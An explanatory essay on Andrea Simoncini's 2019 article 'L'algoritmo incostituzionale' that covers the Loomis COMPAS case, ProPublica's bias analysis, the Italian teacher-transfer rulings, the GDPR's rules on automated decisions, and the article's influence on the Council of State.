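# Andrea Simoncini's "L'algoritmo incostituzionale" (2019): its argument and its reception

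## The cases and rules the article starts from, 2013–2018

*L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The Unconstitutional Algorithm") is an article by Andrea Simoncini, professor of constitutional law at the University of Florence. It appeared in February 2019 in BioLaw Journal, an Italian review of law and the life sciences that the University of Trento hosts online. It concerns algorithmic decisions, meaning decisions affecting a person that an automated system takes or that rest on such a system's output. Simoncini draws on a fairly small set of sources: an American criminal case, a journalistic test of the software at issue in it, a series of Italian disputes over where teachers were assigned to work, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018.

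In these debates, the word "algorithm" covers two kinds of program. In a rule-based program, people write the criteria beforehand and the computer applies them. It might, for example, award points for years of service and let the person with the highest total choose first. Anyone with the source code, the program's text as written by its programmers, can in principle trace a result back to the instruction that produced it. In machine learning, programmers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure derives from them the criteria for new cases. Even the programmers may be unable to understand those criteria, as Simoncini points out, and the output is typically a probability with no explanation of causes. Carloni (2020) makes much the same distinction in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, a study of automated decisions before Italy's administrative courts. A right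 to read source code is therefore very useful for challenging a rule-based program's decision, but possibly of very little use when the criteria were learned.

### *State v. Loomis*

In February 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who prosecutors said had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement left the other counts as "read-in" charges, which a judge may still consider at sentencing. The judge considered them and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

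*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) became famous for a dispute over a risk assessment attached to the presentence report, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion describes in detail. The assessment came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that the company Northpointe, now equivant, designed to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and gives three scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism (reoffending). Each score compares the defendant with a group of people who have similar histories, and does not estimate how likely that particular defendant is to reoffend.

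Loomis scored high on all three. The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. But the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge cited the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision in ruling out probation.

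Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on the ground that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy without seeing how it was calculated, that relying on a score about groups had denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the population COMPAS used for comparison came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

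In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all of these arguments. It reasoned that although Loomis could not examine the calculation, he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could verify the 21 questions and answers about his record, and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. Checking the inputs does not, however, show a defendant how they are weighted. The justices thought that including gender made the scores more accurate, since men and women reoffend at different rates. They accepted that it would raise a due process problem if COMPAS were the determinative factor in a sentence, but held that it was not in this case. The trial judge had given independent reasons, and had explained at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

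The use of the score was lawful because the score did not determine the sentence. The evidence for this was largely the judge's own account, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

The court also set limits for the future. Judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, nor as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. They must state which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, among them that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies raised the question whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. (Simoncini has the vendor supplying these warnings; the opinion places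 them in the presentence report.)

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and insisted that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked how the tool worked and got few answers, yet the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

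Loomis then petitioned the United States Supreme Court. According to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Court asked for the federal government's views and, on 26 June 2017, declined to hear the case. The government's brief, as Simoncini summarises it, accepted that such tools can raise constitutional questions but again relied on the point that the algorithm had not been the only ground for the sentence. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin judgment stood but did not become national law.

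### ProPublica's test and the vendor's reply

The caution about minority offenders drew partly on work that was then only weeks old. In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica had published a test of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and explained its methods in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Broward mainly used COMPAS to decide on release before trial, so the journalists kept the 11,757 people with pretrial assessments, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They compared errors using the 7,214 people for whom they had two years of information, and treated a medium or high score (five or above) as a prediction of reoffending.

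The predictions were about equally accurate overall for black and white defendants (63% and 59% correct), but the errors ran in opposite directions for the two groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positives: share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negatives: share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 27.99% | 47.72% |
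| Share of those with a medium or high score who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

Simoncini's article gives the false positive rates as 45% and 25%; the figure for white defendants should be 23%.

ProPublica's test is limited to pretrial scores in one Florida county and does not cover sentencing in Wisconsin. ProPublica also checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75% of people to the wrong records. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) criticized how the journalists had put together the two-year datasets.

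Northpointe made a more basic objection. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the finding of racial bias outright and argued that ProPublica's statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company preferred a measure that statisticians call predictive parity, which requires that the same proportion of people with high scores go on to reoffend in each group. The bottom row of the table shows that COMPAS came close to this.

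A made-up example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why the two sides could read the same data so differently. In group A half reoffend, and in group B a quarter do. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people flagged reoffend.

Group A has 500 reoffenders, and the score flags 300 of them. If those 300 are 60% of all flags in the group, the other 200 flags fall on people who did not reoffend. Group A has 500 such people, so its false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. Group B has 250 reoffenders, and the score flags 150 of them. At the same 60%, group B has 250 flags, of which 100 are wrong. But 750 people in group B did not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 100 out of 750, or about 13%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who did not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

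Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general form. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a score has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any score with predictive parity would have had some imbalance in its errors.

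Unequal error rates therefore do not prove, on their own, that the scoring is defective, but they can still cause harm. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and shows that where a high score brings a stricter penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties. The base rates are also uncertain, because ProPublica counted new arrests. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate rises without any difference in conduct. That possibility matters for Simoncini's argument because he uses COMPAS as his example of a predictive algorithm built on data that already reflect an unjust reality.

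### The Italian teacher assignments

The Italian cases are less dramatic. Law 107/2015, a school reform that its backers called *la buona scuola* ("the good school"), required the education ministry to settle a very large number of first postings and transfer requests. The ministry used software, supplied by the private company HPE Servizi, that was meant to take account of all the legal and factual variables. Many teachers ended up in areas they had not asked for or had listed only as a last resort.

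A teachers' union, Gilda-Unams, asked to see the algorithm under Law 241/1990, the general statute on administrative procedure, which gives people with an interest in a case access to administrative documents. The ministry refused on the grounds that source code was not an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected the program in any event.

The regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio (2017), rejected both arguments in judgment 3769. According to Simoncini, the court reasoned that the algorithm in practice decided where each teacher went, so it was the substance of the administrative procedure and fell under the right of access. It did not matter that neither officials nor teachers could read code, because experts could read it and explain it. Once the right of access applied, intellectual property was not a valid reason for withholding the document, a conclusion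 opposite to the Wisconsin court's on trade secrets.

After its victory, the union had four engineers from two Roman universities examine the code that the ministry had handed over, according to Molise Tabloid, a local news outlet. The engineers called the code confused and redundant, and said that it mishandled its input data and was written in two programming languages, one of them from the "prehistory" of computing. This is one party's assessment, but Loomis had no means of making this kind of criticism.

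In the 2017 judgment, the court also considered in passing whether the ministry could leave such decisions to software. It thought so, because the power involved was bound. In Italian administrative law, a power is bound when the law regulates what an authority must do so fully that no room for choice remains, as when it works out a seniority bonus from a statutory table. A power is discretionary when the law fixes the ends and the authority chooses the means, weighing the public and private interests at stake, as when it decides whether a new road justifies taking someone's field. The reasoning is that a program can carry out a calculation like the bonus because there is nothing left to weigh. The judges indicated that their answer would have been quite different for discretionary power.

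A year later the same section of the court had to rule on the transfers themselves. Teachers whom the state had hired under the 2015 law brought one of these cases to challenge the whole national transfer procedure of 2016, as the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, recounted in *sentenza 8472 2019* (2019). TAR Lazio found for the teachers in judgments 9224–9230 of 2018, in much stronger language than before. It held that computer procedures, even perfect ones, could never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgment. The official must remain the *dominus*, or master, of the procedure, and software may play only an instrumental and auxiliary role. The judges based this on the statutory rights to take part in a procedure and to receive reasons, and on constitutional provisions on equality, the right to a defence in court and impartial administration.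 They also warned of an "Orwellian" prospect of officials giving up control.

The 2018 judgments leave little of the distinction between bound and discretionary power, since the transfers had been the court's own example of bound power. The court relied instead on the duty to give reasons. The same section returned to this duty in TAR Lazio's *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), explaining that without reasons, neither the person nor, later, a judge can follow how the authority reached its decision, and the right to a defence suffers. By then the Council of State had begun to take a more favourable view of automation.

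### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR is the most general set of European rules on algorithmic decisions that Simoncini had to work with, and it binds both companies and public bodies. None of the rulings above was based on it, however. It does not apply in Wisconsin, and the Rome court relied on the Italian constitution and Law 241/1990. Even in Europe, a case like Loomis would mostly fall under the GDPR's companion, Directive 2016/680, which covers the use of personal data by police and criminal justice authorities.

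Articles 13 to 15 require the "controller", whoever determines why and how to process someone's personal data, to inform that person when collecting the data directly (Article 13), when obtaining them from elsewhere (Article 14) and when the person asks (Article 15). The controller must disclose the existence of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person. This duty expressly covers decisions within Article 22, and only the phrase "at least in those cases" extends it to others. It is not obvious that the duty would apply to a tool like COMPAS, which leaves the final decision to a judge.

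Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Lawyers commonly read this as a ban. The exceptions are wide:

- **Contract (a).** The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller. The controller must then take suitable protective measures, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.
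- **Legal authorisation (b).** Union or national law authorises the decision. Here that law must itself lay down suitable measures to protect the person, and Article 22 does not spell out a minimum. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, an Italian article on automated public recruitment, singles out this exception as the one that opens the door to automated administration.
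- **Explicit consent (c).** The person has expressly agreed. The same minimum safeguards apply as for contracts.

Simoncini lists the exceptions in a different order from the Regulation, with contract as (b), but then writes that the minimum safeguards apply "except in case b", which is correct only under the Regulation's lettering. A reader who follows his list would wrongly conclude that these safeguards don't apply to contracts.

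Recital 71 goes further than the Regulation's articles. Only the recital mentions a right to "obtain an explanation" of the particular decision, which is more than general information about a system's logic, and only the recital says that solely automated decisions should not concern children. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU act. They help courts interpret the articles but do not create obligations by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, whom Simoncini cites, had already argued that the Regulation contains no right to such an explanation.

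The passage on discrimination is also in the recital. It requires that a controller who profiles people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make data inaccurate, minimize the risk of error, and prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, health or sexual orientation. In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on automated decisions. Simoncini reads them as treating many of the recital's principles as binding on the national authorities.

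## What the article argues

Simoncini begins with Sophocles's story of Oedipus (pp. 63–65). The oracle at Delphi tells King Laius that his son will kill him, and later tells the son, Oedipus, that he will kill his father and marry his mother. Both men try to escape the prophecy, and by trying they bring it about. Simoncini follows the jurist Sabino Cassese in holding that the two kings' gravest fault was to let a prediction guide them although nobody had given them an intelligible explanation for it. He remarks that the oracle is always right but never gives reasons, and he calls predictive algorithms the new oracles of the twenty-first century.

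The story also includes a worry about self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a high risk score could lead to a longer prison term, which could make someone lose the job that would have kept them out of trouble. Simoncini retells this part of the story, but he bases his legal argument on the missing reasons.

Simoncini moves from Delphi to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name in 1948 (pp. 65–67). Wiener's hypothesis was that communication and control work in much the same way in machines and in living things. He took the name from the Greek word for a ship's steersman, which is also the root of the Latin word for government. Simoncini thinks this link matters because law and cybernetics both try to make collective behaviour predictable. He traces information technology, neuroscience and genomics back to Wiener's idea and thinks they share a reductionist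 outlook, in which any complex problem, including human intelligence, breaks down into a finite series of simpler ones. They also give a new kind of power to whoever owns and runs the machines.

### From means to subject

Simoncini's central claim (pp. 67–71) is that people increasingly use machines to make decisions, where before they used them to carry decisions out. The claim relies on a distinction that legal theory inherited from Aristotle, between the agent, who starts a course of action, and the means, which helps to cause the result but has no discretion of its own. Much of the law depends on this distinction, including its doctrines of intent and negligence, administrative discretion and proportionality. Technology has always counted as a means. Until recently, for example, nobody would have thought of holding a car responsible for the death of someone it struck.

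He supports this with the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, which defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and act on them without outside control. But the passage he quotes also calls this autonomy "purely technological", so it gives little support to the idea that a machine is a subject in the moral sense. A weaker claim is easier to defend and is all the rest of the argument needs: the official or judge whom the law treats as the author of a decision may no longer be the one who really made it.

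The change happens directly when people ask an automated system for a decision or an assessment. It happens indirectly when people decide for themselves but use information that technological platforms have selected for them. Simoncini's starkest example of indirect change is Myanmar, where the military used fake Facebook accounts to spread false stories and incite violence against the Rohingya minority. He considers indirect change far more important than direct change, but sets it aside as too large a subject for the article. His three principles therefore protect defendants and job applicants but do little for voters reading a news feed.

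### How he reads the two sets of cases

Simoncini thinks that the American and Italian courts' positions mirror each other, despite the opposite outcomes (pp. 76–77). Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighed his answers, and he lost because the Wisconsin justices tolerated a secret algorithm that had been only one factor in the sentence. TAR Lazio granted the Italian teachers' union access to the source code because the software had decided the postings by itself. In 2018 it added that software may only serve the human official. On this reading, both courts accept non-exclusivity, the principle that an algorithm may support a public decision but may not replace the person responsible for it.

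The reading fits the 2018 judgments but fits the 2017 one badly, because there the court accepted that software could decide alone where the power was bound. Simoncini responds by asserting that all public decisions involve some weighing, "even when they are entirely bound" (p. 77). He gives no argument for this claim, which conflicts with the definition of bound power he cites. The convergence is also narrower than it looks, because the Wisconsin court accepted non-exclusivity in place of disclosure. Simoncini wants both, so the American ruling supports only half of his position.

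He then asks whether European law contains general principles for such cases, and finds three in the GDPR.

### Knowability

People have a right to know that an algorithm is deciding about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic (pp. 77–79). Simoncini calls the second half comprehensibility and thinks the first is useless without it. For public authorities he links both to the right to good administration in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which obliges an administration to give reasons for its decisions. (He cites this as Article 42; it is Article 41.)

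Simoncini finds a weakness in the right to learn an algorithm's logic. The right presupposes a chain of reasoning that someone else can retrace and check, which machine learning may not supply. With neural networks, he suggests, the demand for information about the logic "might not make sense" (p. 79).

Simoncini wants algorithms to be not only reasonable but also *razionabile*, a word he adapts from canon law, meaning intelligible by ordinary rational standards. A decision can be reasonable, in the sense that it suits its purpose, even if nobody can follow how it was reached. His requirement rests on a theory of why law binds people. If a legal rule or decision has force because it gives people a reason to act, then it is not obvious why anyone should obey a decision without intelligible reasons, even a highly accurate one. Readers who think that law binds because a competent authority issued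 it will find this less troubling, although they may still want reasons so that a court can review the decision.

### Non-exclusivity and the practical force of the algorithm

Programmers call a design "human in the loop" when it needs a person's participation to produce its result. Article 22 of the GDPR appears to require something similar for serious decisions. Simoncini considers this principle intrinsically weak (pp. 79–83).

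The exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent are so wide that Simoncini wonders when the rule would ever apply. He is most scathing about consent, which he calls a mere fiction that shields technology companies from liability. Anyone who refuses loses access to services such as Google, Gmail and YouTube. This criticism is persuasive for large online platforms, but it has little to do with his own two cases, since nobody asked Loomis or the teachers for consent. Legal authorisation is the important exception for courts and public offices.

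Simoncini's list of these exceptions (p. 80) contains a slip that seems to leave contracts without the minimum safeguards. He makes another on page 83, where he writes as if the safeguards applied to every permitted automated decision. Article 22(3) of Regulation (EU) 2016/679, the GDPR, does not extend them to decisions that a statute authorises. The correct text helps his argument, because statutory authorisation, the exception that matters most for public authorities, has no fixed list of minimum safeguards.

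Simoncini's main objection is to what he calls the "overwhelming practical force of the algorithm", and it would remain even if the exceptions were narrow. He states almost as a law that once an automated system enters a human decision process, it tends over time to capture the decision (p. 81). He stresses that people follow the system because doing so is convenient, regardless of its accuracy.

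Simoncini gives several reasons. An automated assessment relieves the decision-maker of the work of examining the case and justifying the result. It also makes the decision seem scientific and neutral, which gives it an authority that Simoncini considers unfounded. Finally, it acts as a default option, a concept he takes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudging". People can depart from the suggested choice, but only with considerable effort and at some risk to themselves. For example, a doctor who overrules a diagnostic machine and turns out to be wrong is in a worse position than one who followed it.

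An injured person would also have to prove that the decision rested on the algorithm alone, which Simoncini calls a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is practically impossible to give. The official can always reply that they only consulted the system and then independently agreed with it. This problem explains why capture goes unpunished more than why it happens. It leads to his most usable proposal, that courts should regard non-exclusivity as respected only if the human can give their own reasons for agreeing, or can at least provide information about the logic used.

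The claim is psychologically plausible, but Simoncini presents no measurements. He doesn't report how often judges or officials depart from a score, or whether they do so less often as the years go by. A claim about what happens "over time" needs that evidence. Loomis is not enough, since it is a single case in which the judge denied that the score had made any difference. Simoncini also overstates his case when he calls the principle "entirely ineffective" (p. 81). The EU's data protection authorities had already taken the view that routinely applying a machine's output, without any real influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. Merely formal approval by a person is therefore no defence in principle, though it is still a problem to prove that the approval was merely formal.

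Simoncini finds an Italian precedent in the Constitutional Court's case law on *automatismi*, rules that attach a fixed consequence to a category of people and do not let the judge consider the individual (pp. 81–82). The Court has struck down several such rules, including ones on repeat offenders, compulsory pre-trial custody and immigration policing. Simoncini regards the legal presumption, which treats one fact as established because another has been proved, as the forerunner of automated prediction.

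In 1972 the Court upheld a presumption that certain offenders were dangerous if they had been found not responsible for their acts. It reasoned that common experience, assessed objectively and uniformly, could show that future crimes were probable enough. Parliament abolished presumptions of this kind in 1986 and required a finding of dangerousness for each person. According to Simoncini, the Court has consistently held in other cases that no automatic rule may remove all of a judge's discretion where rights or punishments are at stake. But a defender of risk scores could cite the 1972 reasoning, since a well-tested score may be a better guide than common experience.

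The analogy is also limited because a statutory presumption binds the judge by law, so a court can remove it by striking down the statute. A risk score influences judges who remain formally free to disregard it. Simoncini seems aware of this, because he immediately asks whether requiring a human decision-maker can still protect anyone (pp. 82–83). The safeguards in Article 22 have the same weakness, because the human who steps in may also defer to the machine, and people can't usefully contest a decision whose logic they don't understand.

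### Non-discrimination and the structurally unconstitutional algorithm

Simoncini argues that an algorithm that discriminates is unconstitutional in itself, even if it is comprehensible and a human takes a real part in the decision (pp. 84–86). He calls this third principle, non-discrimination, "latent" because he finds it only in recital 71 of the GDPR.

For Simoncini, an algorithm is structurally unconstitutional when it discriminates because its data already reflect an unjust reality. He explains this with the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", which means that an algorithm can only reflect the quality of its data. He compares the problem with the error that David Hume found in theories of natural law, deriving an "ought" from an "is". The data record how society has treated people, and the algorithm turns that record into a standard for future decisions.

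The argument mixes two faults. Data may be false, as when police overlook one group's offences and the records show too few of them, or it may accurately describe an unjust world. "Garbage in, garbage out" describes false data, while Hume's point applies even to perfect data, since no record of what people did can settle how the state ought to treat them. A forecast of reoffending is still an "is". The "ought" enters when a judge or a legislature attaches a penalty to it, so the fallacy lies in how people use the forecast, and correcting the data would not remove it.

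COMPAS is Simoncini's evidence for bad data, but ProPublica's error rates cannot carry that weight. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and did not examine the data from which Northpointe had built the tool. Unequal error rates can also arise from sound data, as Chouldechova's formula implies. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They set three conditions:

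- Among people with a given score, the share who reoffend matches that score in each group.
- Those who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Those who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates. The proof applies regardless of how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk unaided faces the same conflict.

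None of this shows that the COMPAS data were sound. Arrests are a poor record of offences. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

More recent work supports Simoncini's suspicion but complicates his explanation. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) analyzed the Broward County records with methods for separating causes from correlations. They found that the data were racially biased and that common prediction models made the bias worse. If so, "garbage in, garbage out" is incomplete, because a model can also add bias. They refer to these records as COMPAS's training data, but the arrests in them came after the scores, so the finding applies more to models trained on such records than to how Northpointe built its product.

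*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) has a different emphasis and traces unfairness to differences between the groups' data. If the two groups had identical data, any algorithm that ignored group membership would pass every test of equal treatment. When the data differ, an algorithm can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one. These differences need not be errors, which complicates Simoncini's remedy of correcting the input data (pp. 85–86). *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that when the groups' base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction. Partial correction is possible but reduces predictive power. A court that wanted to enforce algorithmic non-discrimination would therefore have to decide which inequality matters and how much accuracy to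 give up to reduce it, and Simoncini's article offers no test for either decision.

The principle of non-discrimination is also less "missing" than the heading of this part of the article suggests. Article 3 of the Italian Constitution guarantees equality, and Simoncini himself quotes TAR Lazio invoking it against automated procedures (p. 75). Article 21 of the EU Charter prohibits discrimination. Within data protection law, Article 22(4) of the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. For policing and criminal justice, where a European COMPAS would belong, the chapter on principles in Directive 2016/680 prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. Simoncini mentions this directive only in a footnote. Recital 71 adds technical duties on statistics and data that the GDPR's articles do not spell out for profiling,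 so his complaint is best understood as being about missing means of enforcement.

### Precaution, hybrid law and education

Simoncini's remedies start from uncertainty about technology (pp. 86–87). Technology changes faster than anyone can test it, many of its uses are still unknown, and some systems will reach accurate conclusions that humans cannot understand in terms of cause and effect. Environmental law has long dealt with uncertainty through the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

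Constitutional precaution extends this to fundamental freedoms. Under this principle, uncertainty about the harms of a technology, including artificial intelligence, is not a legitimate reason to leave it unregulated. Simoncini calls for effective rules that are both supranational and supra-legislative, meaning that they apply across borders and rank above ordinary statutes. These rules would aim to prevent violations that would be hard to repair once a technology has spread. He dismisses the belief that new technology automatically brings freedom and democracy as a myth that powerful companies promote for profit.

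Rules of that rank would hold a national parliament to a higher standard when it authorises automated decisions by ordinary statute, as Article 22 now allows. Simoncini doesn't say who would adopt them, though, or how serious a possible harm must be before they apply. His wording of the precautionary principle also omits the Rio Declaration's reference to cost, which appears only in a footnote quoting the declaration (p. 86). The omission matters because delay can harm people too, and he accepts that some new discoveries are of very great value for the quality of life (p. 88). He mentions Sunstein's criticism of strong versions of the principle but does not answer it.

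Simoncini argues that constitutional law must reach engineers while they are designing a system, because it is often too late to intervene once they have built it. This requires a "hybrid" constitutional law, a term taken from hybrid car engines, that can be expressed in the language of technology (pp. 87–89). Privacy law has already moved in this direction. It went from remedies after the harm to prevention, and then to protection by design, which builds safeguards into a system, and by default, which applies the protective setting unless the user changes it. Simoncini adds protection "by education", which means teaching science and engineering students why data protection, freedom and comprehensible algorithms matter.

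His example of hybridisation is USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). It sets out seven principles:

1. awareness of possible bias
2. access and redress for people whom a decision harms
3. accountability of institutions for the algorithms they use
4. explanation of procedures and of particular decisions
5. data provenance, a record of how the builders collected the training data
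6. auditability
7. validation and testing

Simoncini overstates the authority of the USACM statement. He writes that every developer must sign its principles as part of the association's code of ethics (p. 88), but the statement is only "consistent with" that code and only encourages explanations. He also mistakes USACM for an association of computational mechanics. It was the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) notes that the council's statements do not necessarily represent the association's views.

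The content of the principles is more useful to Simoncini than their status. He quotes those on awareness and explanation, but the one on data provenance deals most directly with his worry about unjust data. The accountability principle also suggests a way around the problem of opaque systems, since it holds institutions responsible even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result.

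Simoncini has less confidence in companies such as Google that ask panels of outside experts to certify their algorithms as ethical or fair, because the review comes too late, after the company has already paid for the design and analysis (p. 89). This objection is fair, but education and professional codes depend on the goodwill of engineers and their employers. They also fit poorly with his demand for rules that rank above legislation, and Simoncini does not explain how the binding and voluntary parts of his programme would work together.

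Simoncini ends with the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, whom he calls an unheeded prophet (p. 89). In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse described a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" in advanced industrial society. He argued that independent thought and political opposition lose their critical function when a society seems increasingly able to satisfy people's needs. Simoncini applies this to automation, where people give up autonomy so that machines will take over their tiring mental and physical work. Fundamental freedoms might then become useless without anyone having to deny or violate them.

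## The three principles in Italian courts and in legislation since 2019

Two months after Simoncini's article appeared, the Council of State took a far more favourable view of software than TAR Lazio had in its 2018 rulings on the teacher transfers. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, it held that procedures in which the computer leads directly to the final decision should generally be encouraged. It was referring to serial or standardized work with large numbers of applications, certain and verifiable data, and no discretionary assessment. The judges expected automation to shorten these procedures and leave less room for an official's negligence or bad faith. Carloni notes that the idea was not new, since the same court had remarked in 1995 that machines do not become inattentive during repetitive tasks.

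In exchange, the court subjected the program to the rules that govern administrative acts. It reasoned that the technical rule inside an algorithm remains a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies. Simoncini sets out the consequences in a later book chapter, *Amministrazione digitale algoritmica. Il quadro costituzionale*. The rule must meet the usual standards of publicity, transparency, reasonableness and proportionality. It must leave no discretion in its application, so the people who write it must provide a solution for every possible case, however improbable. The authority must weigh the interests at stake in advance, and must keep testing and updating any system that learns. A judge must be able to review the whole process, including how the programmers built the system and handled the data.

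The remark about learning systems fits poorly with the rest, because a machine-learning system does not contain a solution that somebody wrote beforehand for each new case. Nicotra and Varone (2019) nevertheless read the ruling as a charter for the use of algorithms in administrative procedure, and the court soon extended it.

### Judgment 8472/2019

The next case was the education ministry's appeal against one of TAR Lazio's 2018 rulings. The software had sent the teachers to distant provinces although posts were free in the provinces they had asked for. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its directives. The Consiglio di Stato rejected the appeal in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), but for different reasons from TAR Lazio's.

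The judges distanced themselves from TAR Lazio's "Orwellian" warnings and called for an unemotional approach. They also refused to apply the whole of Law 241/1990 to automated procedures, because Parliament had written it before the technology existed. They no longer limited automation to bound powers, since they saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions, especially technical ones. Automation would still be easier and more extensive where the power was bound.

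One of the court's reasons was similar to a claim in Simoncini's article. The court doubted that the distinction between bound and discretionary power still held, because every exercise of authority requires at least some checking of the choice against the law's purposes. Simoncini had written that even entirely bound decisions involve weighing. He concluded that no public decision could be left wholly to a machine, whereas the court used a similar premise to allow machines to be used in discretionary decisions.

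The court set two minimum guarantees for any use of algorithms in public decisions. People must be able to know in full which system the authority uses and which criteria it applies. The decision must also be attributable to the body that holds the power, and that body must be able to check whether the result is logical and lawful. As "confirmation", the court then drew three principles from European law: knowability, non-exclusivity and algorithmic non-discrimination.

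Knowability is the most demanding of the three principles as the court describes them. It covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it produces decisions, which priorities it applies and which data count as relevant. The authority must also explain the legal rule behind the technical formula. Software companies cannot refuse disclosure on grounds of confidentiality, because they accept the required transparency when they supply software for the exercise of public power.

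Knowability was also the principle that decided the point about the software. Nobody could work out why teachers with a given place in the ranking had not received the posts they could expect, and the court held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. In judgment 2270 the teachers had proved particular breaches of the law, but here the method itself was at fault. The ministry had merely assumed that the program's operations were lawful, when it should have proved this and explained it in technical terms. (The ministry also lost on a separate point, the unequal treatment of special-needs teachers.)

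Full automation was not the court's ground for annulling the transfers, and the court did not find that the algorithm discriminated against a protected group. It even repeated that automated procedures leading directly to a final decision should be encouraged. Its statements on non-exclusivity and non-discrimination were therefore general guidance, and it left open how much a human must do in an automated procedure.

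### The wording of the judgment and the article

Point 15 of the judgment, on the three principles, closely matches pages 77–86 of Simoncini's article, published ten months earlier. The two texts give the principles in the same order and often in the same words.

| Subject | Simoncini, February 2019 | Consiglio di Stato, December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter | "applicazione specifica dell'art. 42" (specific application of Article 42) | "diretta applicazione specifica dell'art. 42" (direct specific application of Article 42) |
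| Reach of non-exclusivity | "potremmo dire di diritto globale" (we could say of global law), with *Loomis* as the example | "di rilievo anche globale" (of global importance too), with *Loomis* as the example |
| Human contribution | "capace di controllare, validare ovvero smentire la decisione automatica" (able to check, validate or refute the automated decision) | the same words |
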